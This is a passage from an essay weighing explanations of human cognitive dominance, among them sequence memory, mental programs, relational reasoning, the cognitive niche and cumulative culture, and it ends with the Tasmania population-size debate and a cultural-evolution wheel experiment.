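Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist start from a more basic ability, memory for the order of events. In *Memory for stimulus sequences* (2017), they argue that other animals have only a limited ability to tell ordered sequences apart. Their evidence is largely a reanalysis of 108 experiments on 14 species of birds and mammals. The animals made systematic errors, in some cases even after thousands of trials, on tasks that people master within tens.

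The proposed reason is that each stimulus leaves a memory trace that fades, and that the animal relies on the strength of these traces because it has no record of their order. Suppose a pigeon must peck after a red light followed by a green one, but not after green followed by red. When green comes second, its trace is usually stronger, so the pigeon usually gets it right. But a long red light followed by a brief green one may leave two traces of about equal strength, so the pigeon confuses the two orders. A mathematical model based on such traces predicted the animals' performance with an average error of 5.9% across 68 data sets.

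Planer and Tennie (2025), in *Magnus Enquist et al.'s The Human Evolutionary Transition*, a review of the 2023 book, explain how this relates to human dominance. An animal with ten possible actions may need a thousand attempts to find the right series of three, and a million to find the right series of six. Inborn biases help, and so does learning backwards from a reward. A chimpanzee that has eaten termites from an open mound comes to value open mounds, and can then learn how to open one. People can do better by copying a long sequence from someone who already knows it, including mental sequences such as the steps of long division. Enquist and his co-authors conclude that planning and reasoning are largely cultural skills, which people learn from one another, and that modest genetic changes in memory and mental flexibility made this possible.

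Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues (2022), in *Symbols and mental programs*, propose instead that only humans attach discrete symbols to their concepts and combine these symbols into nested *mental programs*, rather like computer code. For example, someone could remember a zigzag path through the eight corners of an octagon as a list of eight positions, or as a short instruction: cross to the mirror-image corner, move the starting point along by one, and do this four times. Dehaene and colleagues worked out the shortest program for each of many paths. People made more mistakes remembering the paths that needed longer programs, although every path had eight steps. Combining symbols also produces new concepts from old ones, such as a square defined as a four-sided figure with equal sides and equal angles. Dehaene and colleagues suggest that this ability may have affected analogy, teaching and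 the understanding of other minds.

None of these theorists wrote with Carlsmith's list in mind, so the middle column below gives only the closest match.

| Special ability | Closest on Carlsmith's list | What would refute the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Recursion in language | Communication | Another species that builds open-ended, nested expressions |
| Reasoning about abstract relations | Deduction, explanation | An animal that matches two relations whose members have no visible likeness |
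| Building and sharing scenarios | Imagination, planning | An animal that combines imagined events into new plans and shares them |
| Shared intentionality | Cooperation, learning | A person who grew up alone but reasoned far better than an ape |
| Memory for sequences | Memory | An animal that learns arbitrary orders of stimuli about as fast as people do |
| Mental programs | Explanation, memory | An animal that, like people, finds patterns easier when a shorter program describes them |

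### Do other animals lack the ability?

The first premise is hard to establish because an animal can often pass a test in a simpler way than the experimenter had in mind. In one test of relational reasoning, the animal sees a sample pair of identical objects and has to choose another identical pair over a mismatched one. Apes have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed a version with more items in each display. Penn and colleagues reply that the animal need only judge how varied each display looks. They cite baboons that succeeded with displays of 16 icons. When the experimenters cut the sample to two icons, the baboons fell to chance if the icons differed but did as well as before if they matched. An animal judging variety would be expected to do this, since two different icons are only slightly more varied than two identical ones. The same change made no real difference to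 people's performance.

This is good evidence about those baboons, but weaker evidence about what animals can ever do. Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, points out that nobody yet knows which early experiences lead children to relational thought, and that animals given the same experiences might do better.

The evidence on sequences is also mixed. *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes* (Lind, Vinken and colleagues, 2023) extended the research to our closest relatives, and bonobos too struggled to learn the order of stimuli, according to Stockholm University's *The sense of order distinguishes humans from other animals* (2023). But Renner, Patterson and Subiaul (2020) found that orangutans could learn arbitrary sequences by trial and error, and failed only in some conditions where they had to learn by watching. Enquist and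 his co-authors can answer that an animal may learn a chain of actions link by link without remembering the order as a whole. Songbirds are harder for them to explain. Planer and Tennie cite evidence that some untrained birds copy sequences of sounds that they would not otherwise have produced, which seems to require remembering the order they heard. The best reply is probably that this memory works only for song. In that case, humans differ from other animals because they can use such a memory for anything.

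Hauser and colleagues qualify their claim in a similar way. They suggest that some animals might use recursion to find their way or keep track of social relations, and that the human novelty may lie in making it available for other purposes. Finding recursion in bird navigation would then not refute them, although it would change what they have to explain. Their own study compared people with tamarins, which are small monkeys. People quickly learned the rule that syllables of one type must be followed by the same number of another type. The tamarins failed to learn it in three experiments, but did learn a simpler alternating rule. However, counting is enough to follow the harder rule, so even learning it would not prove a grasp of nesting.

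A comparison with baboons provides striking evidence for mental programs. People, including Himba adults in Namibia with little or no schooling, detect an odd shape much more easily among squares than among irregular four-sided figures. Twenty baboons showed no such advantage, even after extensive training. Van Kerkoerle (2023) found that monkeys that had learned to connect one stimulus with another showed brain responses only for the direction they had learned, and suggests that only people readily reverse such a link, as they do between a word and its object. Dehaene and colleagues admit that some results from macaques suggest the opposite, and that nobody has done enough of these tests with chimpanzees.

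Evidence about whether apes understand other minds has also weakened the premise. Seed and Tomasello predicted in 2010 that research would confirm that apes cannot understand false beliefs. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues, including Tomasello, reported that apes watching a film tended to look towards the place where a deceived person would wrongly search. Researchers still dispute whether the apes were attributing a belief to that person. Orangutans and bonobos have also saved a tool for up to 14 hours before using it, which is some form of planning, though it does not obviously involve imagining a nested scenario.

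### Do the other abilities depend on it?

Language is the ability most often proposed as the one the others depend on. Penn and colleagues accept that it extends human thought enormously, but argue that nested sentences would be of little use to a creature without nested thoughts. They also argue that reasoning about hidden causes would help even an ape that could tell nobody about it. If so, recursion in speech does not explain dominance on its own. Giving it to an otherwise unchanged ape would add nothing, as in the earlier example where one of the two multiplied quantities was zero.

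Brain scans also count against a simple form of the language theory. When people followed geometric sequences with their eyes, the active regions overlapped with those used for mental arithmetic, while the classic language areas were inactive or even less active than usual. A defender of the theory could say that learning to speak shapes other circuits in childhood, which then work without language. Penn and colleagues object that this leaves open the main question of why language reshapes only human minds. Deaf children who learn to sign late have lasting difficulty with some tests of reasoning about other minds, but their logical and causal reasoning is still far beyond that of any other animal.

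The scans created a problem for Dehaene as well. In *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, he had examined the idea that a unique representation of nested, tree-like structures lies behind language, mathematics, music, tool use and the understanding of other minds. By 2022 he and his colleagues had concluded that no single core circuit is responsible, and that several parallel circuits each have their own symbols. On the revised theory, mathematics and language use separate circuits with a similar design. To keep a single cause, Dehaene and his colleagues need a change that gave many circuits this design at once, which would be hard to distinguish from the brain-wide change that Cantlon and Piantadosi propose.

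Penn and colleagues disagree with Tomasello, arguing that better social skills could hardly explain why people also reason better than other animals about physical causes and spatial relations. The cultural intelligence hypothesis addresses this objection by tracing physical reasoning to perspectives and symbols that children first acquire socially. But each step from playing with others to reasoning about levers needs its own evidence. It isn't enough to show that children play with others before they reason about levers, because they also walk before then.

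### Did it come first?

Linguistic behaviour does not fossilise, as Hauser and colleagues remark, and neither do relational reasoning or shared goals. Arguments about which came first therefore rely mostly on which abilities would have been useful without the others. Penn and colleagues favour relational thought over language on these grounds, but they allow that relational thought might have evolved to meet the demands of language, and they prefer the view that the two developed together. That view is sensible, but accepting it means giving up the third premise.

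Archaeological evidence helps a little in judging two of the candidates. Enquist and his co-authors think better sequence memory was an advantage because human children grew up slowly among many adults they could learn from. Planer and Tennie point out that researchers usually link such conditions to shared child care, which was probably in place by the time of *Homo erectus*. Yet they find few or no clear signs of cumulative culture until about 800,000 years ago or later. The gap may be as long as a million years. A small improvement in memory could have taken a long time to show its effects, especially in small populations, but then something other than memory has to explain when cumulative culture appeared.

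Dehaene and colleagues treat the ability to draw a zigzag as a sign of mental programs, and they cite a shell from Java on which *Homo erectus* engraved zigzags about 540,000 years ago. Their example raises a similar difficulty, because if the engraving is good evidence, a species that never came close to dominating the planet already had the special ability. If the engraving isn't good evidence, the date of the ability is unknown.

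### When each ability can be a product of another

The theories are also difficult to separate because a supporter of one can usually redescribe the others as its consequences. One example is the child who sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Penn and colleagues would say that the child is comparing roles. For Dehaene and colleagues, the child could be running a short program, "the place where X lives", with a different value of X each time. Tomasello might say that the child is using a skill that began with comparing one's own view with someone else's, and Enquist and his co-authors might say that the child is using a mental routine learned from adults. All four explanations are compatible with the child succeeding and the ape failing.

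Some theorists question whether the ability another has singled out is a cause or an effect. Lupyan's *Taking symbols for granted* (2008) accepts that animals do not handle relations as people do, but asks whether external symbols such as words cause the difference. Penn and colleagues themselves report that teaching children names for relations helps them to notice analogies. *Sequence as output, not limitation* reverses the sequence theory by arguing that many animals' brains already generate nested representations of events, and that long sequences of words are only the form in which human language expresses them. Planer and Tennie object that Enquist and his co-authors hardly discuss how animals learn nested structures. They point to baboons, which react differently to a quarrel within one family and a quarrel between two, and so seem to combine kinship and rank in a single mental model.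 Penn and colleagues explain such reactions by simpler cues, like who spends time with whom.

The capacity view can also account for the special abilities. Granger (2020), in *Toward the quantification of cognition*, suggests that several uniquely human abilities may share a computational core, a kind of memory in which stacks of stored items can contain further stacks. But Granger also argues that the proportions of the human brain are almost exactly what would be expected for its size, and that the search for a special human "organ" of thought has so far failed. On this account, the special ability might be what a primate brain gains when it grows large enough.

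One reply is to give an animal the supposed cause and see whether the supposed effects follow. Researchers have trained apes, dolphins and parrots to use symbols for decades, and according to Penn and colleagues these animals reason no better about analogies or hidden causes than untrained ones. This counts against Lupyan's suggestion, but not decisively, because none of the animals mastered grammar, and Lupyan could say that they never had a full system of symbols. A defender of relational reasoning would answer that the animals failed to master grammar because they could not reason about relations.

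Another reply is that the candidate abilities are less interchangeable than they look. An animal could in principle remember a long list in order without any grasp of nesting. If such an animal reasoned no better than its relatives, sequence memory would look like a minor ingredient. Penn and colleagues also argue that the human lead follows the same pattern in every field, from spatial relations to other minds, and that this suggests a common cause. The pattern may well have a common cause, but it does not favour relational reasoning over any other ability that works in every field, or over greater capacity.

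In the reply *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (autapomorphies are traits that a species has and its close relatives lack), Suddendorf (2008) explains why comparing living species is so uninformative. The gap between humans and apes looks like a clean break because all the closely related hominids are extinct. Humans and chimpanzees have been evolving separately for about six million years, and whatever changed in the human line during that time now appears as a single difference. If *Homo erectus* were still alive, psychologists could test whether it had shared goals without recursion, or a good memory for sequences without analogies. Without such cases, Suddendorf wrote, it is "premature" to conclude that one trait explains the whole difference.

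## The view that many abilities reinforce one another

Perhaps no single ability explains human dominance. In *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, Laland and Seed (2021) reviewed research on foresight, tool use, problem solving, social understanding and communication, and concluded that no trait found only in humans explains human performance on its own. Some animals rival people at particular tasks, but no other species does so across the full range. They call humans "flexible cognitive all-rounders", and they think people became so because progress in one area helps progress in the others.

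Two-year-olds, for example, quickly learn to use a tool by watching someone else. But when children have to make a tool by themselves, such as by bending a wire into a hook, they don't seem to do better than other flexible tool users until they are eight or nine. A crow has also managed the hook task. A five-year-old who is skilled with pencils and tablets therefore owes much of that skill to other people. Foresight also benefits from other people, because they can discuss an imagined future and correct one another's forecasts. In the puzzle-box study mentioned earlier, only the children managed the three-step solution, and the individuals who got furthest were those with the most imitation, teaching and spoken instruction. Several abilities therefore seem to have contributed together.

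### Shared parts

Scientists who study the history of life have reached a similar conclusion. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that humans could evolve only through one or more extremely improbable "hard steps". In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024), Mills, Macalady and colleagues doubt that the origin of human intelligence was such a step. They point out that other lineages have nearly every trait that seems necessary for human technology, including tool use, creativity, abstraction, a sense of self, social behaviour, communication and the passing on of learned behaviour.

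This standard is easy to meet, since a trait can exist in another lineage in a very weak form. Mills and colleagues even count the chemical signalling of microbes as rudimentary cognition. Laland and Seed similarly accept that language as a whole may be unique to humans but say that its components are not. Someone who thinks language made the difference could agree about the components and reply that their new arrangement is the special ability, just as the first clock was new even though gears and weights already existed. Shared components are therefore compatible with the combination view, but its defenders also have to show that the components improved one another.

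### Understanding others and wanting to share

MacLean (2016), in *Unraveling the evolution of uniquely human cognition*, describes the simplest such combination. It pairs the ability to represent what others see, know and intend with the motive to share goals and information, familiar from Tomasello's theory. Chimpanzees competing for food take account of what a rival can see, so they have some of this ability. But apes do not point at things merely to share an interest in them, and they tend to do badly when a person helpfully points to hidden food. Children start to point to share interest, and to understand helpful pointing, around their first birthday.

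Marmosets and tamarins may have the opposite mixture. In these small monkeys, other group members help mothers raise their young. A comparison of 15 primate species found that the amount of this help best predicted how readily animals acted to benefit others. Neither these monkeys nor great apes have anything like human culture. MacLean suggests that the monkeys have the motives but lack the understanding, while great apes have some of the understanding but not enough of the motives.

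Marmosets have brains of about eight grams and lack many abilities besides an understanding of shared goals, so comparing them with another species is less convincing than experiments within one species, which keep the animals' abilities the same. Chimpanzees work together more successfully when the food they will win is spread out than when it is in one pile that a single animal could seize. They evidently know how to cooperate in both cases, but do worse in the second because they do not tolerate one another near the food. Intolerance can also stop one chimpanzee from getting close enough to learn from another.

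### The cognitive niche

The best-known theory of mutual reinforcement is that of the *cognitive niche*. John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term in a 1987 paper, according to the Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Forever Fresh…from the archives*. A niche is roughly the way a species makes its living. Apart from fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of some other organism that would do better to keep it, so prey evolve speed or armour and plants evolve poisons. Humans get around these defences by reasoning about cause and effect, for example by building traps or soaking the toxins out of a root. A hunter can improve a trap in an afternoon, while the prey needs many generations to evolve a response. Tooby and Leda Cosmides later called this *improvisational* intelligence, in contrast to the *dedicated* intelligence that works on one kind of problem. (Defenders of the cultural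 view doubt that individuals can improvise this well.)

In *The cognitive niche*, Pinker develops the theory around three human traits: technical know-how, cooperation among people who are not relatives, and language with grammar. Each makes the other two more valuable. One of his examples, the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos, can be used to show how all three traits reinforce one another.

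1. **Know-how gives people something worth describing.** A cloud of a particular insect at the entrance shows that an armadillo is using the burrow. Crust from old termite nests burns slowly and gives off thick smoke. The hunters light some at the entrance, look for smoke rising from the other holes and seal those with earth. Then they put their ears to the ground, listen for the animal and dig.
2. **A technique worth describing makes language more useful.** A learner who hears why the insects matter need not repeat years of trial and error. The teacher loses little by explaining, because someone who gives away a fish no longer has it, but someone who teaches fishing can still fish.
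3. **Language makes it more useful to have trustworthy partners.** Advice costs the speaker a few seconds and may feed the listener for years. Favours that are cheap to give and valuable to receive are the kind that unrelated people can profitably exchange, provided they return them. Language also lets people agree on favours to be repaid later. With enemies, there is little reason to share information at all.
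4. **Trustworthy partners make new techniques possible.** On one hunt, after several holes had turned up nothing, a man tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot and marked the spot. He then laid the vine along the ground to measure the distance, and they dug down to the armadillo at the first attempt. A person working alone could not have twirled the vine and listened above it at the same time, and the group now had another trick to describe.

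The hunt is convincing evidence that the three traits work well together in people who already have all of them, but not that each caused the others to evolve. For that to have happened, small improvements in one trait must have made the benefits of improving another outweigh the drawbacks when our ancestors still had little of any of the three.

Pinker suggests some reasons why this might have happened in our lineage. Our ancestors had grasping hands, inherited from life in the trees, and walking upright left those hands free to carry and make things. An idea about how to alter a branch is more useful to an animal that can act on it. Meat provided concentrated food for a growing brain, hunting favored those who could outwit their prey, and living in groups let skills spread. Pinker concedes that it may be impossible to say precisely why our ancestors entered this niche and other animals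 did not, because there is only one case.

A made-up calculation shows why a feedback loop might do little for one species and a great deal for another. Suppose that know-how improves by one unit, and that the resulting gains in language and cooperation add another half unit of know-how. That half unit adds a further quarter, and so on, with the total approaching two units. If each gain is nine tenths as large as the one before, instead of half, the total approaches ten. If each gain is as large as the one before, growth continues until something else stops it, such as the energy needs of a larger brain. Apes could have much the same kinds of links between abilities as people and still gain little, because their links are weaker.

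Whiten and Erdal (2012), in *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, find such feedback hard to detect in apes. They suggest apes' abilities may be too limited, and apes use what they know about other minds mostly for their own ends or to compete.

### What this implies for separate explanation

On this view, each ability may be necessary for human dominance, but there is no single answer to how much each one contributed, as with the multiplying causes in the earlier example.

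Even if know-how makes language more useful to a species, it causes language to improve only if something responds to that added usefulness. Laland and Seed think this happened within childhood, over the history of a culture, and over evolution. Human childhood offers an unusually long opportunity. In the front part of the cortex, genes involved in connecting neurons are most active about five years after birth in humans, but only several months after birth in chimpanzees. Upbringing helps apes too, since those raised by people do better on tests than other apes, but it does not close the gap with humans.

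An ability could therefore have started the process without explaining dominance on its own. Suppose our ancestors became slightly more tolerant of one another, and this made teaching worthwhile, which in turn favoured better language and tools. Greater tolerance would have started these changes, but it would have achieved very little if language and know-how had stayed at the level of other apes.

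### Is the list too easy to lengthen?

Theorists include different numbers of abilities in the combination. MacLean lists two and Pinker three. Whiten and Erdal list five: cooperation, egalitarianism, understanding other minds, language and culture. Laland and Seed list six areas, including general-purpose thinking. A theory with such a flexible list is hard to refute. If Neanderthals turned out to have tools, language and cooperation much like ours, a defender could always name another ability that they lacked.

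Egalitarianism illustrates how hard it is to separate the effects of these abilities. Whiten and Erdal surveyed accounts of 24 foraging societies on four continents, and in all but one, people shared food, especially meat, across the whole band according to need. They argue that sharing and cooperation support each other, because people join a hunt more willingly if they can expect a fair portion. That is plausible, but these societies also have language, culture and an understanding of other minds, so the survey cannot show what would happen to cooperation without egalitarianism, or to egalitarianism without language. Whiten and Erdal admit that direct evidence for the whole system of links is difficult to cite, and they rely largely on reasoning.

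One reply is that a longer list commits its author to more claims. There are 6 possible influences among three abilities, 20 among five, and 72 among Carlsmith's nine. Each can be tested, and an ability should stay on the list only if losing it would weaken some of the others. This is a good reply if the theorist names the links and tests them, but hardly anyone has tested more than a few. MacLean's short list is easier to refute. A species with an ape's understanding of others and a marmoset's readiness to help, but no sign of shared goals, would count heavily against it.

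### Feedback or a common cause?

A more serious objection is that a single change could have improved all the abilities at once. If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right that the whole mind gained capacity, then language, toolmaking and planning would have improved together even if none of them helped the others.

Laland and Seed themselves provide some of the evidence for this. Like Cantlon and Piantadosi, they point to longer growth of the whole brain, which they consider the easiest way for primates to evolve better cognition. They also note that correlations between animals' scores on different tests could come from one general ability or from several specific ones that are correlated.

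Even motives might have the same source. In a study of 36 species, MacLean and others found that animals with larger brains did better on tests of self-control. MacLean suggests that better self-control could have made humans more tolerant by holding back aggression. But Laland and Seed point out that the study's two tests do not correlate, which makes it doubtful that both measure self-control. MacLean also suggests that a fall in the activity of testosterone and similar hormones changed both social motives and the understanding of other minds. The hormonal change would then be a common cause separate from capacity.

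Defenders of the feedback view can accept that the brain grew as a whole. They argue that growing such an energy-hungry organ was worthwhile because know-how, language and cooperation made one another more useful, and a larger brain improved all three. Brain growth, the common cause of these abilities, is then also part of the feedback loop. The remaining disagreement is whether the abilities would have developed as far without their effects on one another.

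Pinker proposes a genetic test of his theory, which implies that natural selection should have acted on many genes whose effects are concentrated in intelligence, language or sociality. There should be no such pattern if the decisive change was one large mutation, or if it affected only general properties of the brain such as its size. Pinker's evidence dates from 2010 and is weaker than it looked then. One of his examples is the gene *FOXP2*, which differs slightly between humans and apes. Damage to it impairs speech and grammar. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a more varied set of human genomes and found no evidence of recent selection on *FOXP2*, though selection may have acted earlier. Another example is *ASPM*. Damage to this gene produces an abnormally small brain, so it looks more like a gene for overall size, which fits the rival theory. Even finding many selected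 genes would not show that the abilities reinforced one another, because each change could have been useful by itself.

A better test would improve one ability without changing general capacity. The other abilities should then improve after a delay if abilities reinforce one another, but stay the same if they had risen only because of a common cause.

An experiment with silver foxes comes close to such a test. Experimenters bred the foxes for tameness, and the tame foxes also became more responsive to people's cooperative signals than foxes from an unselected line, though nobody had bred them for that skill. Perhaps calmer foxes pay more attention to people and so learn more from them, which would fit the feedback theory. But breeding for tameness also alters hormones and the timing of development, which might have affected both traits directly.

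Some evidence from people is easier to interpret. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had grown up using a new sign language when it still had few signs for thinking and knowing. These adults did poorly at predicting what a person with a false belief would do. Two years later, they had learned more such signs and their predictions had improved. Their brains had surely not grown, so this is good evidence that language can improve the understanding of other minds. But the study covers only the effect of one ability on another within a lifetime, and contact with younger signers may also have helped.

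To test the evolutionary claim, MacLean recommends comparing the many species of macaque, which are closely related but differ greatly in how well they tolerate one another. If the more tolerant species are also better at cooperating and at learning from others, and differences in brain size do not account for this, then a common increase in capacity could not be the explanation, though shared hormonal effects still could. To rule out those effects, researchers could raise young macaques of an intolerant species among tolerant ones and see whether they become better at learning as well as more tolerant.

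## The view that accumulated culture explains dominance

The theories discussed so far mostly attribute human dominance to the abilities of individual minds. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think it comes mainly from what people learn from one another. In *The cultural niche*, they accept that the average person is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds, but they think nobody could survive on these abilities alone. They ask the reader to imagine being marooned in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where winter months average between −25°C and −35°C.

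### What an Arctic winter requires

The first problem is staying warm. The Central Inuit, who include the Netsilik people of King William Island, made their best winter clothes from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. Caribou hairs contain air, so the fur insulates better than that of seals or polar bears. A bell-shaped parka held in heat but let moisture escape when the wearer threw back the hood. The women sewed waterproof boots with a complicated double stitch, using bone needles so fine that they made holes narrower than the thread.

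The Inuit had no trees to burn, so they carved lamps from soapstone and fuelled them with seal fat, using moss for the wick. They lined their snow houses with hanging skins, which kept the walls near freezing while the air inside reached 10–20°C.

Hunting caribou required a bow powerful enough to kill from a distance. Many peoples use a long bow of springy wood such as yew, but the Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler, so their bows had to be short. A short bow bends more sharply, so thickening it for more power can break it. The Inuit instead made the limbs thin from front to back and wide near the centre, with a backward curve that stores more energy. They also lashed a web of sinew to the side that stretches when the archer draws, because sinew withstands stretching better than wood or antler.

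These techniques also depend on one another. A lamp is useless without seal fat, and getting seal fat takes a harpoon, warm clothes and knowing where seals breathe. A castaway would have to solve several of these problems at almost the same time, which leaves little room for trial and error.

### Lost explorers

Two expeditions to the same Arctic island illustrate how survival can depend on local knowledge. Sir John Franklin sailed from Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in 1846. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all of them died of starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food. The Netsilik had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island in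 1903–1904. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds. He went on to complete the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

Group size complicates the comparison, because Franklin had 129 men and Amundsen's party numbered seven. The Netsilik lived in small groups, in a region that *The cultural niche* describes as unproductive even by Arctic standards, so more than a hundred men in one place might have starved even with Netsilik skills.

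A smaller party in a warmer place also failed. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 men into the forest of the Isthmus of Darien in Panama, where monkeys and the indigenous Cuna lived well. When their fishhook broke, they could not make a working replacement. They poisoned themselves by eating toxic plants and a toad, and six died before a survey party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

These cases are good evidence that people need local knowledge and cannot quickly work it out for themselves. They don't show how much an ape would gain from the same knowledge. Amundsen survived because the Netsilik had knowledge to teach him and because he could learn it within two winters.

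### Lost technologies

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide better evidence, because they were living in a familiar environment. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members, and custom required the survivors to bury people with their possessions. Explorers who wintered with them in 1853 and 1861 found that they had no kayaks, no bows and no leisters (three-pronged fishing spears). Their snow houses lacked the long entrance tunnels that keep in heat. They could not hunt caribou, and they caught few of the plentiful fish in local streams.

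Around 1862, a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. Their new kayaks were of the broad Baffin Island type, so they had evidently copied the visitors' design. For about forty years before that, they had remembered that kayaks and bows existed and had strong reasons to make them, but had not done so.

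The group was tiny, however, and may have had nobody with the right talent, so its failure doesn't prove that no individual could reinvent the kayak. But the failure does suggest that a group's skills depend partly on its size.

### Why copying has to do more than save effort

A defender of the cognitive niche might accept all this and say that clever individuals invent things, and that everyone else then copies them cheaply. Boyd and his co-authors reply that copying would do nothing for a population if saving effort were its only benefit:

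1. When few people copy, most of those they copy have worked out for themselves what suits present conditions. Copiers get the same knowledge without the effort, so copying spreads.
2. As copying spreads, more people copy other copiers. If conditions change, more of them end up with out-of-date behaviour.
3. Copying goes on spreading until it pays no better than learning for oneself. The population is then doing only as well as it would if nobody copied.

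Culture therefore makes a population more successful only if it helps people produce better knowledge. Boyd and his co-authors suggest three ways it could do so. People can rely on their own experience when it is clear and copy others when it isn't. Each generation can start from the best design so far and make small changes, which are much easier to get right than large ones. And people can copy whoever is most successful, even if they don't know why that person succeeds.

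The keel of the West Greenland kayak came about partly in this way. Hunters could not fire guns from kayaks because the boat veered off course as they took aim. In 1824 a well-known hunter named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak by fixing a wooden plate to the stern, in imitation of a ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment, which turned out to work. Fifty years of small improvements followed. Luck and prestige both mattered, but the process began with Reimer's deliberate experiment.

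### How a small population can lose a skill

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) uses a mathematical model to explain how a group could lose a skill without anyone in it becoming less intelligent. In the model, each of *N* learners tries to copy the most skilled person.

- Most copies are worse than the original. The most common result falls short by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn.
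- The results also vary, by an amount β. A few learners do much better than the rest, through luck or experiment, and this raises the average copy above the most common one by 0.577β.
- The best of the *N* learners is better than the average by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. This person is the one whom the next generation copies.

Adding these together gives the change in average skill per generation:

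change = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill rises only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is seven times β, the group needs about 620 learners; if it is eight times β, about 1,670. Henrich estimated that Tasmania had roughly 800 people learning any given skill when Europeans arrived, so a skill with the first ratio would have kept improving there, while one with the second would have decayed. These ratios are only illustrative, since Henrich had no measurements of α or β for real tools and hoped that experiments by archaeologists would supply them.

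He wanted to explain the case of Tasmania. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans came, its people used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and sewn bark canoes. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period, which fits the model if they were easier to learn to make.

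Henrich uses a comparison with Tierra del Fuego to answer the objection that Tasmanians may have given up tools that were no longer worth making in their climate. Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, is also cold and surrounded by sea, but people there used nets, harpoons and sewn canoes, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

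### The dispute over population size

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both Henrich's model and his account of Tasmania. They point out that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. A person could make one by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against something rough. Yet Tasmanians went on making woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes, which are harder to make. This is a serious problem for Henrich, because on his model the harder skills should have disappeared first. His longer list of losses includes many things that Tasmanians may never have had. Even the fish bones that vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago are uncertain evidence of lost fishing skills, since they may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals.

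The critics also doubt that learners seek out the most skilled person, because foragers often learn from their parents. Henrich's paper had considered this: in his model, if people copy the best person only some of the time, change is slower but the number of learners needed stays the same. That result assumes that people who copy a parent lose no skill on average, which seems generous. In a reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue that children usually learn from their parents first and later from anyone who does better. For example, the Aka, foragers in central Africa, learn from great hunters.

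Comparisons of living societies give mixed results. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, and only two, both of food-producing societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) also found that population size predicted both the number and the complexity of tools among 40 farming and herding groups. Among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running short of food is a better predictor than population size, according to the surveys described in *Expanding the causal menu*. The results for hunter-gatherers matter more here because hunter-gatherers were the first people to spread across most of the world.

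Henrich and colleagues answer that what matters is how many people share information, which a census of one group does not measure. Ben-Oren, Strassberg and colleagues (2023) simulated the effect of such sharing in *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*. In their simulation, an isolated group of 200 people maintained about 40 tools. When it had contact with a group of 400, it maintained about 135, as many as an isolated group of some 370 would have, even though fewer than one person moved between the two groups in every 300 steps of the simulation. If real contact has such large effects, a census is a poor test of Henrich's theory. But rare contact is also very hard to detect, which makes the theory difficult to test outside the laboratory.

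Laboratory studies do not settle the matter either. A review, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, reports that larger or partly connected groups accumulate more improvements. But in a 2019 study by Nicolas Fay and colleagues, in which 543 people made paper planes, designs improved over the generations when each person learned from one predecessor and not when each had two or four to learn from, perhaps because participants could not keep so many designs in mind. If so, people need enough memory to benefit from a larger population.

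The cultural view doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. All the societies in these comparisons have cumulative culture, so culture could explain why humans differ from apes even if population size doesn't explain why the societies differ from each other.

### A wheel that improved without being understood

In *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether people have to understand a technique to improve it. They used a wheel that rolls down a sloping track, with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. According to CNRS, the French national research centre, two things determine the wheel's speed. It goes faster with the weights close to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass is higher.

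Participants took turns in chains of five. Each saw the last two settings the previous person had tried and how fast the wheel had gone, then had five attempts to make it faster. Each participant then looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels improved along the chains, but scores on this test of understanding did not.

In other chains, participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked. This did not noticeably change the rate of improvement. Derex and colleagues found that most of the theories covered only one of the two physical factors, and that people who inherited such a theory explored a narrower range of settings.

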